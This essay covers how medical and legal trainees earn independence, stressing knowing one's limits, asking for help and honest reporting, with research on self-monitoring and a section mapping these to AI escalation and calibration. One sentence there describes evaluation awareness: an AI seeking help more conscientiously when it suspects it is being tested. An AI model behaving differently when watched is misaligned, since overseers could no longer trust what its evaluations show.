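# Knowing one's limits and seeking help as a condition for entrusting autonomy

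## Why skill alone does not justify working unsupervised

After finishing their studies, doctors and lawyers work for a year or more (in medicine, usually several) under a senior colleague who answers for the result. They gain independence task by task as evidence of their readiness builds up, an arrangement called graduated autonomy. Medical educators use the term entrustment for a supervisor's decision, at each step, to let a trainee do a given task with a specified, lower level of supervision.

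Before letting a trainee work unsupervised, a supervisor has to expect not only skill but also that the trainee will notice when a case is too hard, get help with it, and be honest about what they know and what they did. Developers, hospitals and regulators now face a similar decision about AI systems, some of which handle cases without a human reviewing each one. Utah, for example, has licensed an AI system to renew prescriptions, on terms that specify when a human takes over.

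### How trainees gain independence

In the United States, a new doctor trains after medical school in a residency, a hospital post in one specialty. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) sets the rules for these programmes, and its *Common Program Requirements (Residency) including FAQs* (2026) defines three levels of supervision. Under direct supervision, the senior doctor is in the room for the key parts of the encounter or watches over a live link. Under indirect supervision, the senior doctor is not watching but is immediately available to advise or come in. Under oversight, the senior doctor reviews the care afterwards and gives feedback. First-year residents must start under direct supervision. After that, the level depends on the resident's training and ability and on how complex and how acutely ill the patient is, so the same resident can see one patient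 alone and another under direct supervision on the same day.

Educators who judge residents task by task use a finer scale. They assess "entrustable professional activities", pieces of work that a supervisor can hand over whole, such as doing a lumbar puncture in a child or chairing a meeting with a patient's family. In *Entrustment as Assessment* (2016), the Utrecht researcher Olle ten Cate described a five-level scale for them. At level 1 the trainee only observes. At level 2 the trainee acts with a supervisor in the room, at level 3 with a supervisor at some distance, and at level 4 without supervision. At level 5 the trainee supervises juniors. *Entrustment in physician-patient communication*, a study that polled experts in repeated rounds, tied these levels to years of training. Between 90% and 95% of the panel put first-year trainees at level 1, and 75% to 85% put third-year trainees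 at level 3.

STFM, the Society of Teachers of Family Medicine in the US, describes the levels by where the supervisor is: in the room at level 2, elsewhere in the clinic or hospital at level 3, and off-site but available for questions at level 4. A resident at level 4 consults faculty "as needed" and judges that need alone, which is the main reason skill is not enough. A supervisor at home can't see a mistake coming and stop it, as one in the room could, and knows only what the resident reports by phone. Each step towards independence therefore shifts more of the job of spotting trouble from the supervisor to the trainee.

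Supervisors make most entrustment decisions informally, every day, for the case in front of them. Ten Cate distinguishes these ad hoc decisions from formal ones, a one-off recognition that the trainee may do the activity unsupervised from now on. Canadian residency programmes keep the two separate. Cheung, Bhanji and colleagues, in a handbook chapter for programme directors, explain that a supervisor who gives the top rating, "I did not need to be there", is describing only the case just observed, not authorising the resident to do the task alone next time. A competence committee makes the formal judgement, from many observations by different supervisors.

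In *Entrustment Decision Making in Clinical Training*, ten Cate, Hart and colleagues (2016) warn that careless entrustment endangers patients, and that holding back too much can hamper trainees' development towards unsupervised practice. A programme can't make itself safe by always supervising its trainees, since it would then produce doctors who have never worked alone.

Legal training follows the same pattern with fewer stages. In Canada a law graduate "articles" under an experienced lawyer, called the principal. The Law Society of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Articling Guidebook for Principals and Students* (2026) sets a term of at least 52 weeks. For the first 12, the principal or another approved lawyer must accompany the student to any court appearance. After that the student may appear alone if the principal is satisfied that the student is competent and prepared. At the end of the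 term the principal certifies the student's skills and character, and must consider whether the student could cope even as a sole practitioner, with no colleague in the office to consult. In British Columbia, according to the Law Society of BC's *Student and principal obligations*, the principal attends court with the student until "completely satisfied" that the student can appear alone. Students there may not give an undertaking (a lawyer's binding professional promise) unless a supervising lawyer gives it too.

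In England and Wales, a trainee barrister, or pupil, begins with a non-practising period. The Bar Standards Board's *Part 4 For Authorised Education and Training Organisations AETOs* puts this at six months of a normal twelve-month pupillage. Under the Board's *Part 4* rules for pupils, the pupil may not take client instructions during that time, except to attend hearings and take notes with permission. The supervisor then certifies that the pupil has completed the period satisfactorily, and the Board issues a provisional practising certificate.

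Future solicitors need two years of qualifying work experience, of which the training contract with a law firm is one form. A solicitor confirms that the experience took place, but the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) tests competence by examination. *Employers and qualifying work experience* states that confirming the experience does not involve judging the standard of the candidate's work. Nobody who watched the candidate work therefore has to vouch that the candidate knew when to ask for help. The older training-contract route came closer to entrustment, since the SRA's regulations for it require the supervisor to verify a training record that includes the training principal's appraisals.

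### Noticing, asking and reporting

The disposition that supervisors rely on consists of three acts, and a trainee can be good at one and bad at another.

Discernment of limitations means recognising that a case is beyond what one can safely do alone. Psychologists distinguish two judgements that can contribute to it. Self-assessment is a general judgement of how good one is at something ("I'm good at central lines"). Self-monitoring is a judgement, during a particular task, of whether one is about to go wrong ("this line isn't going in as it should"). A trainee could overestimate their general ability and still stop at the right moment.

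Help-seeking means acting on the recognition of one's limits by turning to someone more able or better informed. People who recognize their limits don't automatically ask for help. A resident can see that a dose looks odd and still decide not to wake anyone at three in the morning.

Truthful reporting covers what the trainee knows, how sure they are, and what they did. A resident who phones a supervisor for advice but describes an examination they never did has recognized a limit and sought help, but has still misled the supervisor.

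Ability is only one of the four conditions for trust that ten Cate lists. The others are reliability, meaning conscientious and predictable work; humility, which he defines as discernment of one's own limitations together with willingness to ask for help; and integrity, which includes honesty and truthfulness. *Achieving good medical practice*, the UK General Medical Council's (GMC) guidance for medical students, requires them to recognise the limits of their competence, ask for help when necessary, and explain their level of competence clearly to anyone who supervises them. *Good medical practice* also requires qualified doctors to work within the limits of their competence, and the GMC's *Leadership and management* guidance adds that they must be willing to ask colleagues for advice.

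The SRA's *Statement of solicitor competence* includes disclosing when work is beyond one's personal capability, recognising one's mistakes and difficulties, and knowing when to seek expert advice. The SRA's *Threshold standard for competencies*, which has five levels, shows when in a career this starts to matter. People at level 2 take some steps on their own judgement but need supervision for the case as a whole. At level 3, the standard for qualifying, they move cases forward on their own judgement, "recognising when support is needed". New solicitors must therefore notice for themselves when they need help, because a supervisor no longer routinely checks their work.

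The clearest case of skill without discernment is in the Canadian rating scale for residents, which came out of surgery. The rating just below the top is "I needed to be in the room just in case". As Cheung and colleagues reproduce it, it describes a resident who works independently but is unaware of the risks. Such a resident needs no prompting and may get through the whole operation well. The supervisor still can't leave, because if something began to go wrong the resident might not see it. (Cheung and colleagues admit that supervisors often find it hard to tell this resident from one who is ready.)

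ACGME requires each programme to set guidelines for when residents must contact a supervisor, and each resident to know the limits of their authority. A resident who follows these guidelines will call about the listed events whether or not they feel they need help. *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026), a revision that ACGME put out for comment in September 2026, would keep the three levels of supervision from July 2028. It would also require each programme to have a written policy on how it assesses readiness for conditional independence, and on how and when residents must talk to the supervising clinician about a patient's complexity, acuity and changes in condition. No list will cover every case, though, so residents will still have to judge when to seek help with unlisted ones.

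### The same acts in AI systems

Research on AI systems has its own vocabulary for much of this. Most of the terms have a close human counterpart.

| Term | Plain meaning | What it resembles in a trainee |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | The system puts a question to a person during a task, then carries on with the answer | Phoning the supervisor for advice and keeping the case |
| Abstention | The system declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong or the question cannot be answered | Saying "I don't know" |
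| Escalation | The system passes the decision on a particular case to a human | Handing the case to the supervisor |
| Deferral rule | The rule, written or learned, that sorts cases into those the AI decides and those a human decides | A programme's list of events that require a call, or the trainee's own sense of when to call |
| Calibration | Stated confidence agrees with the actual frequency of being right | Being right nine times in ten when "90% sure" |

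Abstention and escalation are easy to run together. A system that abstains has avoided giving a wrong answer, but the case is still open, and if nobody is waiting to pick it up the patient or client simply goes without. Escalation includes the handover. Calibration is a property of the system's confidence and not an act at all. It belongs with noticing: a system that is 99% confident in its right and wrong answers alike has nothing to base a decision to escalate on. (Researchers have formal measures of both calibration and abstention.)

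A deferral rule can fail through a missed escalation, where a case that should have gone to a human did not, or a needless escalation, where the system sends a human a case it would have handled correctly. Both terms apply equally well to trainees. Evaluation awareness is when an AI system recognises or suspects that it is being tested. The worry is that the system may then ask for help more conscientiously than it otherwise would, as a resident might during the week of an assessment.

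### Two trainees and 1,000 cases

Suppose two trainees each see the same 1,000 patients, and their supervisor is always right. Trainee A is the more skilled and, working alone, would get 950 cases right and 50 wrong. A never asks for help, so all 50 errors reach patients.

Trainee B, working alone, would get 900 cases right and 100 wrong. B asks the supervisor for help in 80 of the 100 cases B would get wrong and in 90 of the 900 B would get right, for a total of 170 calls. The supervisor corrects the 80 errors, and the other 20 reach patients.

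So B is twice as error-prone as A but lets through fewer than half as many errors. B is right in 810 of the 830 cases handled without calling, or 97.6%, against A's 95%. To do as well as B without ever asking, A would have to be right in 980 of the 1,000 cases. B should have called about the 20 cases that went wrong, and 90 of the 170 calls B did make were unnecessary. The supervisor therefore takes about two calls for every error prevented. Whether that is a reasonable load depends on the ward. At ten minutes a call, it takes about 28 hours of a senior doctor's time.

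Two variations help to separate what skill contributes from what asking contributes.

| Trainee | Right if working alone | Calls | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, never asks | 950 | 0 | 50 |
| B, asks as described | 900 | 170 | 20 |
| B, makes the same number of calls about cases picked at random | 900 | 170 | about 83 |
| A, asks at B's rates | 950 | 135 | 10 |

The last row assumes that A, like B, would ask about 80% of the cases A would get wrong and 10% of the rest. Skill still matters, since a skilled trainee who asks well makes fewer errors than B and takes up less of the supervisor's time. The random row matters more for the argument, because there B is still as humble and as willing to call the supervisor, yet does far worse than A when the calls are unrelated to where the errors are. B has to ask about the right cases. At B's level of skill, asking must catch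 more than 50 of the 100 errors before B is safer than A.

The example also assumes that the supervisor always answers. If the supervisor answered only half of B's calls, and B went ahead alone otherwise, 60 errors would get through and A would be the better choice. A and B would be equal if the supervisor answered five of every eight calls. A supervisor who always answered but got one in ten of the referred cases wrong would do less damage, raising B's total from 20 to 37, still below A's 50. The count also gives every error equal weight, although some errors are more serious than others. If the 20 cases that B failed to flag were the dangerous ones, and A's 50 were mostly trivial, A could be the better choice.

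Assuming that the supervisor is always right means also assuming that B reports truthfully, because a supervisor on the phone reasons from what B reports. If B says that the patient's abdomen is soft without having examined it, the supervisor can reason faultlessly and still send home someone with appendicitis.

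## How supervisors weigh help-seeking when they grant independence

Trainee B is safer than trainee A only because B calls about the right cases and describes them truthfully. A real supervisor must guess whether a resident will call tonight after knowing them for a few days or weeks, and never sees 1,000 cases with the errors marked. Researchers have studied how supervisors make this guess mostly by watching them at work or asking them about it.

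### Four things supervisors look for

In *Point-of-care Assessment of Medical Trainee Competence for Independent Clinical Work*, Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues (2008) first observed 88 members of teaching teams in internal and emergency medicine over 216 hours of clinical work, and briefly interviewed 65 participants. They then held 36 longer interviews, using short videos to prompt discussion. They analysed the material using grounded theory, in which researchers build their categories from what people say and do instead of testing a hypothesis fixed beforehand.

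Supervisors considered four things before trusting a trainee to work independently: knowledge and skill, discernment of limitations, truthfulness, and conscientiousness. A trainee can fail on any one of these alone. For example, a knowledgeable resident who skips half the examination will be reasoning from bad information. Even a thorough resident can carry out the wrong plan if they don't recognize their own limits.

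*The ingredients of a rich entrustment decision* (ten Cate and Chen, 2020) quotes a clinician from Kennedy's study who explained trusting a trainee by saying, "when he doesn't know, he comes and asks me for help". A supervisor can take a night without calls as evidence that nothing has gone wrong only if the resident reliably calls when stuck. The supervisors in Kennedy's study also had more trust in trainees who volunteered information than in those who admitted an omission or error only when asked.

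Interviews and observation of this kind can show which factors supervisors consider when deciding whether to grant independence, but not how much each one affects the decision or whether the trainees they trusted later called for help when they should have.

### Listening to trainees and checking up on them

Kennedy and colleagues found that supervisors relied on language cues to judge trustworthiness. They have little choice, because much of what a supervisor knows about a patient comes from the case presentation, in which the trainee summarises the history, findings and plan aloud and the supervisor asks questions. *Questioning Competence* (2007) analysed recordings of 26 case presentations in emergency medicine to examine how the attending physicians (the senior doctors in charge) used questions to judge whether the trainee could act independently.

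*How Do Supervising Physicians Decide to Entrust Residents With Unsupervised Tasks?* (Choo, Arora and colleagues, 2014) analysed interviews with 90 residents and attendings. One attending at the University of Chicago said of residents, "If they can't explain things to me, that's when I worry." *Factors Affecting Entrustment and Autonomy in Emergency Medicine* (Santen, Wolff and colleagues, 2018) found similar reasoning among emergency medicine faculty, who took a poor oral presentation as a sign of poor clinical judgment and supervised the resident more closely.

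Supervisors can be misled because some people present well whatever they know. A resident in the Chicago interviews credited their own autonomy partly to "a personality and presenting style" that made others assume competence. An attending there complained that residents have more information than their supervisors and can spin it in ways that are hard to unravel "unless you treat them like a hostile witness on the stand".

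Some of the Chicago attendings checked on residents by looking up laboratory results before the morning round and waiting, without mentioning them, to see whether the resident knew. One such result was a sharp fall in haemoglobin, which can mean that a patient is bleeding. Several attendings treated the first night on call and the morning after it as a test, and let that early impression guide them for the rest of the rotation. For one attending, trusting a resident meant knowing "that it is okay to not check the labs every day".

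Supervisors also rely on what other people see. Hauer, Oza and colleagues (2015), in *How clinical supervisors develop trust in their trainees*, found that supervisors based trust on observation, inference, and information from the team and patients. One emergency physician in the study by Santen and colleagues supervised less when a good nurse was in the room, because the nurse would come for help if the resident did something stupid. In effect, the physician relied on the nurse to call for help if the resident did not.

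The laboratory check catches a resident who hasn't looked at the results, or who pretends to have looked. It is much less useful for judging whether a resident recognizes their own limits. To judge that, a supervisor has to see the resident face a case that is too hard for them, and a good resident may not encounter one during a short rotation.

### From four qualities to five

Ten Cate and Chen reviewed ten studies, most of them based on interviews, to combine what researchers had learned since Kennedy's study. The studies were reported in 13 publications between 2008 and 2018, and their lists of desirable trainee qualities ranged from three items to 24. Ten Cate and Chen sorted these qualities under five headings, whose initials spell "A RICH".

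| Quality | What it covers | Nearest of Kennedy's four |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Acting early and unprompted for patients, the team, safety and one's own learning | None |
| Reliability | Conscientious, consistent and predictable work | Conscientiousness |
| Integrity | Truthfulness, and putting the patient's interests first | Truthfulness |
| Capability | Doing the task in varied circumstances, with a view of the whole situation | Knowledge and skill |
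| Humility | Knowing one's limits, asking for help, accepting feedback, learning from mistakes | Discernment of limitations |

More of the listed qualities fall under capability than under any other heading, but ten Cate and Chen cite eight of the ten studies for some version of knowing one's limits and asking for help.

Agency, the new heading, affects when the trainee asks for help. Several of the studies found that supervisors valued a call made in advance over an urgent one made after the trainee had run into difficulty. For example, a resident who rings at ten in the evening to say that a patient's blood pressure is borderline, and to agree a plan in case it falls, shows much more foresight than one who rings at two in the morning, when it has fallen.

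The five qualities confirm Kennedy's four less strongly than their close match suggests. Ten Cate and Chen included Kennedy's study among their ten, and they acknowledge that its four dimensions influenced how they organised their final themes. They also chose the studies they judged to have contributed most to the debate. Ten Cate had worked on some of these studies, so Chen, who had not, led the coding. The agreement among the ten studies is better evidence than the scheme drawn from them.

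Humility matters more for trainees than a widely used account of trust would suggest. That account, which the management scholar Roger Mayer and colleagues published in 1995, defines trust as willingness to be vulnerable to someone who may be impossible to monitor or control. It lists ability, benevolence and integrity as grounds for trusting a person, but not humility. In *Theoretical foundations of trust and entrustment in health professions education*, Gin, Holzhausen and colleagues (2024) argue that clinical training differs from the general case because the supervisor can still step in. This puts some of the responsibility on trainees, who have to know when to ask for that help.

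On this account, humility is valuable because it makes the supervisor's backup work, so its value should rise as the supervisor moves further away.

### Knowing one's limits or sounding confident

Supervisors could say in interviews that they value humility and still give the difficult cases to whoever sounds most confident. The evidence on whether they do this is mixed.

In the Chicago interviews, Choo and colleagues counted 535 mentions of factors that affected trust, including 39 of medical knowledge, 29 of confidence or overconfidence, 16 of recognition of limitations and 13 of honesty. The 29 combine confidence, which helped residents, with overconfidence, which hurt them, so the counts are not evidence that confidence matters nearly twice as much as knowing one's limits. How often people mention a factor is also a poor guide to how heavily they weigh it in their decisions.

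The attendings used a resident's apparent confidence to gauge true ability. They treated overconfidence, meaning an inability to recognise one's limitations, as a red flag. The residents they described as confident recognised their limits and managed patients effectively, so these attendings didn't see confidence and humility as opposites. Some held it against residents who didn't call. One said, "if you're not calling to check in, then I don't trust your judgment."

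Santen and colleagues give more reason to worry. In their four focus groups, two of faculty and two of residents, at one American emergency medicine programme, faculty were more likely to entrust a resident who was assertive and confident in the initial care of a patient. The study's list of factors affecting trust includes the resident's "apparent self-confidence" but not knowing one's limits. This is weak evidence for a general claim, because the finding about assertive residents rests on one sentence in the paper and that list entry, with no participant quotation to show what faculty meant.

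The setting may explain part of this, because a faculty member was always present in these emergency departments. One described watching quietly while the resident managed well, and stepping in if the patient's condition changed and the resident failed to recognise it. A supervisor who is watching for such changes has less need for the resident to report them. This can't be the full explanation, because Kennedy's study also covered emergency medicine and found that supervisors there did consider discernment. Santen's participants also differed widely. Some attendings hovered over every resident, others were "ghosts", and the attending's temperament seemed to matter regardless of the resident.

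A newer study found that asking for help can make supervisors trust a trainee less. Al-Sulaiman, Heeneman and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing novice supervisors' trust decisions in postgraduate family medicine training*, interviewed 20 doctors in Saudi Arabia with less than five years' experience of supervising. The red flags they named included overconfidence, failure to see that a case was serious, and questions below the level they expected. One recalled a senior resident asking something about a patient's management that a second-year should have known, and said, "So, here I hesitated to trust him."

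It can be reasonable for a supervisor to trust a senior resident less after a basic question. From any question, a supervisor learns that the trainee has noticed a limit and where that limit is. Supervisors expect juniors to need help with difficult things, so a junior's question is mostly reassuring, but when a senior asks about something basic, the gap itself can outweigh the credit for noticing it. This gives senior residents the most reason to hide basic gaps, which supervisors are least likely to check for.

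These were inexperienced supervisors at one institution, and the interviewer worked there too, so they may not be typical. In a broader review, *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, Wiese, Kilty and Bennett (2018) synthesised 90 papers on how trainees learn from senior doctors, leaving out general practice. They list both appropriate confidence and awareness of one's limits among the things that increase trust, but cite more papers for awareness of limits (seven) than for confidence (two). They also report that overconfidence reduces trust. Of the 90 papers, 31 contributed to their account of entrustment and only 17 to their account of seeking support.

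Kleijer, Pool and colleagues (2026), in *Subjectivity in Entrustment Decision-Making in the Clinical Workplace*, call humility and agency seemingly paradoxical expectations, since a trainee is supposed both to ask for help and to act without prompting. A trainee can often meet both in one phone call by saying what they think is wrong, what they would do about it, and which part they are unsure of. A resident who calls only to ask "what should I do?" shows humility but little agency. Supervisors in the studies that ten Cate and Chen reviewed responded well to trainees who offered a plan and anticipated problems.

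How safely a supervisor can rely on a trainee's confidence depends on how often unready trainees also sound confident. Suppose 100 residents are about to work their first night alone. Of the 80 who are ready, 60 sound confident, as do 10 of the 20 who aren't. A supervisor who goes by confidence alone clears 70 residents, of whom 10 (14%) are unready, and holds back 20 who are ready. Now suppose the supervisor adds the quiet laboratory check, and 54 of the 60 ready residents pass it, as do 4 of the 10 unready ones. The supervisor then clears 58, of whom 4 (7%) are unready. The check halves the risk among those cleared but holds back 6 more residents who are ready. If all 100 learn to sound confident because it earns independence, the supervisor can no longer use confidence to judge who is ready but can still use the check.

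None of these studies compared a trainee who voiced doubt with an equally able one who didn't, so none can settle which of the two supervisors reward. The most plausible reading is that supervisors want trainees who know their limits, and fall back on apparent confidence when they haven't had time to find out. Gin and colleagues distinguish trust based on credentials, trust based on first impressions, and trust grounded in accumulated evidence. Confidence should do most of its work in the second of these. In the Saudi programme each supervisor had a resident for three months, after which the resident moved on and had to win over someone new. (Whether trainees know their own limits accurately is a separate matter, and a supervisor can be taken in by a resident who is sincerely mistaken.)

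### Independence by default

Formal decisions ought to depend less on first impressions, because a committee can draw on months of observations. Schumacher, Michelson and colleagues (2022), in *Making prospective entrustment decisions*, interviewed 23 faculty members who sat on such committees in the United States. The committees had to decide how much supervision trainees would need in future situations that nobody could fully specify. Participants described trainees' ability to know their limits and seek help as the foundation of these decisions.

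Most of them also said they presumed trainees were ready to progress and commonly moved them on unless red flags had appeared. They wanted better data about trainees but often didn't have it. In Cincinnati Children's *2022 Research Annual Report*, Schumacher said the finding did not surprise him, but that no earlier study had captured it from participants themselves.

Advancing residents by default unless they raise a red flag fits badly with making autonomy conditional on knowing one's limits and seeking help. A resident who fails to call for help and harms a patient raises a red flag. But a resident who should have called four times and was lucky each time raises none, and neither does one who has never had a case hard enough to need a call. Both advance alongside the resident who asks for help appropriately.

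Some supervisors grant independence while doubting that it is deserved. At workshops and conferences in 2022 and 2023, ten Cate asked clinical educators whether they had ever signed off a trainee without full confidence that the trainee had met critical objectives. Gin and colleagues report that many of the 329 who answered remembered doing so, though the poll was informal and the respondents had chosen to attend these events. Several supervisors interviewed by Al-Sulaiman and colleagues described an everyday version of this, which they called "fake trust". They let residents work alone despite their doubts because too many patients were waiting, and one said there was no other option. Under that kind of pressure, a resident's readiness to ask for help influences the supervisor's decision less than usual, even though it matters more to the patient.

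### What the professional rules require

Professional rules require trainees to know their limits and seek help, so supervisors don't have to rely on hoping that they will. The General Medical Council and the Solicitors Regulation Authority also impose these duties on qualified doctors and solicitors, who may no longer have a supervisor.

The British duties concern the limits of a person's competence, whereas the American residency rules concern the limits of a resident's authority. Rules about authority are easier to follow and enforce because a resident can look up the limits.

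A duty to ask also changes how supervisors ought to judge a basic question. The senior resident in the Saudi clinic who asked the second-year question lost some of the supervisor's trust, but under the British rules would have done what the regulator requires. A regulator can require trainees to reveal their gaps, but has little control over what supervisors conclude when they do. Supervisors must also still decide how much independence to grant. The CMPA, which defends Canadian doctors in legal disputes, leaves delegation to the treating physician's assessment of the trainee, and warns that signing a trainee off on an activity doesn't mean supervision is no longer needed.

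Lawyers' written duties are about as clear as doctors', but there is far less research on how supervisors apply them. The ten studies that ten Cate and Chen combined all concern the health professions, with one on veterinary training the furthest afield. Canadian law societies require a principal to be satisfied that a student is ready to appear in court alone, but their rules don't show what satisfies principals in practice, or whether admitting uncertainty helps or hurts a student. Principals may weigh help-seeking differently from medical supervisors because they can read a student's draft contract before it leaves the office and catch a mistake the student never noticed. In court, a student appearing alone has to notice the mistake without help, much like a resident at night, so principals would have most reason to care there about the student's sense of their own limits.

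## How well people recognise the limits of their own competence

Supervisors who trust trainees to know their limits need them to judge those limits correctly, and even a sincere trainee can misjudge them. Doctors are poor judges of their overall competence. They are better at sensing during a task that they may be about to make a mistake, but they can fail to sense this in the hardest cases, when patients most need them to.

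### Judging one's ability in general

Davis and colleagues (2006), in *Accuracy of physician self-assessment compared with observed measures of competence*, reviewed studies that compared doctors' self-ratings with an outside measure. According to the commentary *In the Literature* (2007), only 17 articles met the review's narrow criteria, and three of them made two comparisons each, for a total of 20. In 13 comparisons, self-ratings had little or no relationship with measured competence, or an inverse one, and in the other seven the relationship was positive. Several of the studies found that the least skilled doctors and the most confident ones assessed themselves least accurately.

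Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, read the review, together with an earlier one, as showing that self-assessments predict performance only weakly to moderately. The review is often cited as showing that doctors can't assess themselves, which slightly overstates this finding. They add that health professionals judge their factual knowledge better than their clinical performance. This makes self-assessment less useful to supervisors, who have to decide about clinical performance.

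The best-known explanation of why the least skilled people judge themselves so inaccurately comes from the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning. In 1999 they tested people on tasks such as logical reasoning and asked them how they ranked against others. On the logic test, as McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) recount in *Skill and self-knowledge*, the bottom quarter performed at around the 12th percentile but on average put themselves at the 68th. The top quarter underestimated themselves, though by less. Kruger and Dunning proposed that unskilled people carry a dual burden, because the knowledge needed to do a task well is often the same knowledge needed to check it. For example, someone who has learned a grammar rule incorrectly will not notice the errors it causes when they check their own writing.

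Much of the pattern could arise without any such burden. Test scores depend partly on luck, so the bottom quarter includes some people who had bad luck. Their scores understate their ability, so even an accurate self-assessment looks like overestimation, an effect known as regression to the mean. People also guess their own rank badly and tend to think they are better than average. Suppose everyone guesses the 65th percentile. Someone at the 12th then overestimates by 53 points, and someone at the 88th underestimates by 23. This reproduces the pattern even though everyone has the same insight into their ability. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, point to the ends of the scale as a further cause, since someone at the very bottom can only overestimate their rank.

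Psychologists still disagree about how much these artefacts explain. *Blocked Presentation Leads Participants to Overutilize Domain Familiarity as a Cue* (2023) describes them as "repeatedly debunked as exhaustive explanations", and *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* cites two of Kruger and Dunning's original experiments as evidence against regression. On the other side, *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* (2024) reports the finding stated in its title.

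McIntosh and colleagues ran the most informative test of the dual burden. They gave 151 current and former university students 48 visual reasoning puzzles to measure skill, then 90 more, asking them to rate their confidence from 1 to 4 after each. Measuring skill and overestimation on separate puzzles removes most of the regression problem. The weaker students still overestimated their rank more (the correlation between skill and overestimation was −0.57). But they were less confident in their answers to individual puzzles than the stronger students were, which is hard to reconcile with the popular picture of incompetent people as boastful.

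The study also separated how well a person's confidence tracks whether their answers are right from how efficiently they use the available information to judge those answers. The measure d′ describes how well someone tells the right answer from the wrong one. Meta-d′, which is estimated from confidence ratings, is the d′ that a perfect self-monitor would need to produce those ratings. The ratio meta-d′/d′ measures how much of the available information the person uses in judging their own answers. A strong student with a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.6 has a ratio of 0.8, and so does a weak student with a d′ of 1 and a meta-d′ of 0.8. McIntosh and colleagues found that this ratio had no clear relationship with ability, but that meta-d′ rose strongly with ability (a correlation of 0.66). Weak students used the information they had about as efficiently as strong ones, but they had less of it.

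The statistical objection implies that unskilled people are not unusually blind to their own errors. This should not reassure supervisors much, because a weak trainee's failure to notice an error is just as dangerous to a patient when it has an ordinary explanation. The objection also does not show that people in general assess themselves well, since it assumes that nearly everyone is bad at judging their own ability.

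### Noticing trouble during a task

Kevin Eva and Glenn Regehr, who study medical education, argued that doctors need to pick out the particular cases that call for more care or someone else's help, and rarely need to know how good they are overall.

In *Knowing When to Look It Up* (2007), Eva and Regehr tested the idea with general knowledge questions. They told participants to answer only the questions they felt confident about and to defer the rest. Participants later had to guess at the deferred questions, so that the researchers could check whether deferring had been wise. Participants avoided questions they were likely to get wrong, and took longer over those they did get wrong. They also chose subject areas in a sensible order given how accurate they were in each.

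In a later pair of experiments, Eva and Regehr (2011, *Exploring the divergence between self-assessment and self-monitoring*) compared the two kinds of judgement directly. They found the usual poor correlation between people's overall estimates and their performance. But performance was strongly related to whether people chose to answer a question, how long they took to decide, and how confident they were in the answers they gave.

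Agrawal, Norman and Eva (2012) let medical students choose whether to answer or defer multiple-choice questions, and concluded that the students had a robust ability to monitor their own chances of success. People with this ability can still miss many of their errors. Suppose a group of students defers one question in three, and would be right on 70% of the questions they attempt and 40% of those they defer. Out of 300 questions, they would attempt 200 and get 60 wrong. They would also have got 60 of the 100 deferred questions wrong. Deferring would therefore catch 60 of the 120 errors, or half, compared with a third if they deferred at random. The other 40 deferrals would be unnecessary, because the students would have answered correctly.

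Similar signs appear in exams that careers depend on. Future doctors in Canada sit the Medical Council of Canada's Qualifying Examination Part I, usually at the end of medical school. The computer records how long they spend on each multiple-choice question, whether they flag it for review, and whether they change their answer. The averages below come from 3,597 candidates.

| What candidates did | When their first answer was right | When their first answer was wrong |
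|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the question | 56.5 seconds | 68.3 seconds |
| Flagged the question | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Changed the answer | 8.4% | 24.0% |

All three differences are statistically solid, but candidates left 90% of their wrong answers unflagged. If trainee B, who would get 100 of 1,000 cases wrong alone, likewise called the supervisor for only 10 of those 100, 90 errors would reach patients. With trainee A, who is more skilled but never asks, 50 would. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the candidates, because a flag in a timed examination is a note to oneself and brings no help. They may have had doubts that they didn't bother to flag.

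Low performers flagged only 4.2% of questions, and high performers 12.4%. On all three measures, the low performers' behaviour also differed least between right and wrong answers. Part of this may be an effect of multiple choice. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors*, point out that weak learners guess more often, and that when a guess happens to be right, a well-founded doubt counts against them as a mistaken one. (McIntosh's puzzles had only two possible answers, so lucky guesses were even easier there.)

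Hu and colleagues avoided the problem by pooling 43 experiments in which 2,406 people studied material, predicted which items they would remember, and then tried to recall them without options to choose from. Better learners were slightly worse at telling which items they would remember, with a correlation of −0.10, because they were underconfident and remembered more of the items they had expected to forget. Predicting one's memory for a list of words is very different from judging one's own diagnosis, so I wouldn't conclude that strong residents monitor themselves worse than weak ones.

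 If strong residents do err towards doubt, the cost is needless calls, which are safer than missed ones.

### Confident on the hardest cases

Someone who can't think of an answer has an obvious reason to defer. Doctors can nearly always think of a possible diagnosis, so it is harder for them to recognise when they have reached the limits of their competence.

For a 2013 paper in JAMA Internal Medicine, Meyer and colleagues gave 118 American general internists four written cases, two easier and two harder. The doctors saw each case in four stages: the history, the physical examination, general test results and the definitive test result. After each stage they listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Before seeing the definitive result, they also said what further help they would want, such as more tests, a second opinion, a referral or reference material.

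The doctors correctly diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones. Their confidence averaged 7.2 on the easier cases and 6.4 on the harder ones. Accuracy therefore fell by about 90%, and confidence by 11%. The doctors asked for more reference material on the harder cases. But they generally did not seek more tests or consultations, according to *Bold and Wrong*, an account of the study by the American malpractice insurer CRICO. More confident doctors requested fewer tests.

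Four written cases are a small sample of medicine, and cases that 94% of doctors get wrong are unusually hard. A confidence rating of 6.4 out of 10 also doesn't necessarily mean that a doctor expected to be right 64% of the time. The result is still worrying, because doctors whose confidence barely falls on harder cases have little reason to ask for help.

Trainees show a similar weakness. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (2021), a randomised experiment, internal medicine residents wanted to consult further resources in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that was not statistically significant. If trainee B called the supervisor at those rates, 32 errors would get through, fewer than A's 50. But B would make 599 calls, almost nine for every error prevented, which at ten minutes each would take about 100 hours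 of the supervisor's time.

The same residents found the cases they got wrong more complex and put more effort into them. They apparently noticed the difficulty but didn't become much more likely to want help. A 2025 study of skin specialists and trainees had a similar result. *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience* tested the detection of melanoma on the face, and found that accuracy was roughly in line with how difficult participants rated the case but didn't seem to follow their confidence. A supervisor on the phone might therefore learn more by asking "how hard is this one?" than "how sure are you?", although none of these studies tested this.

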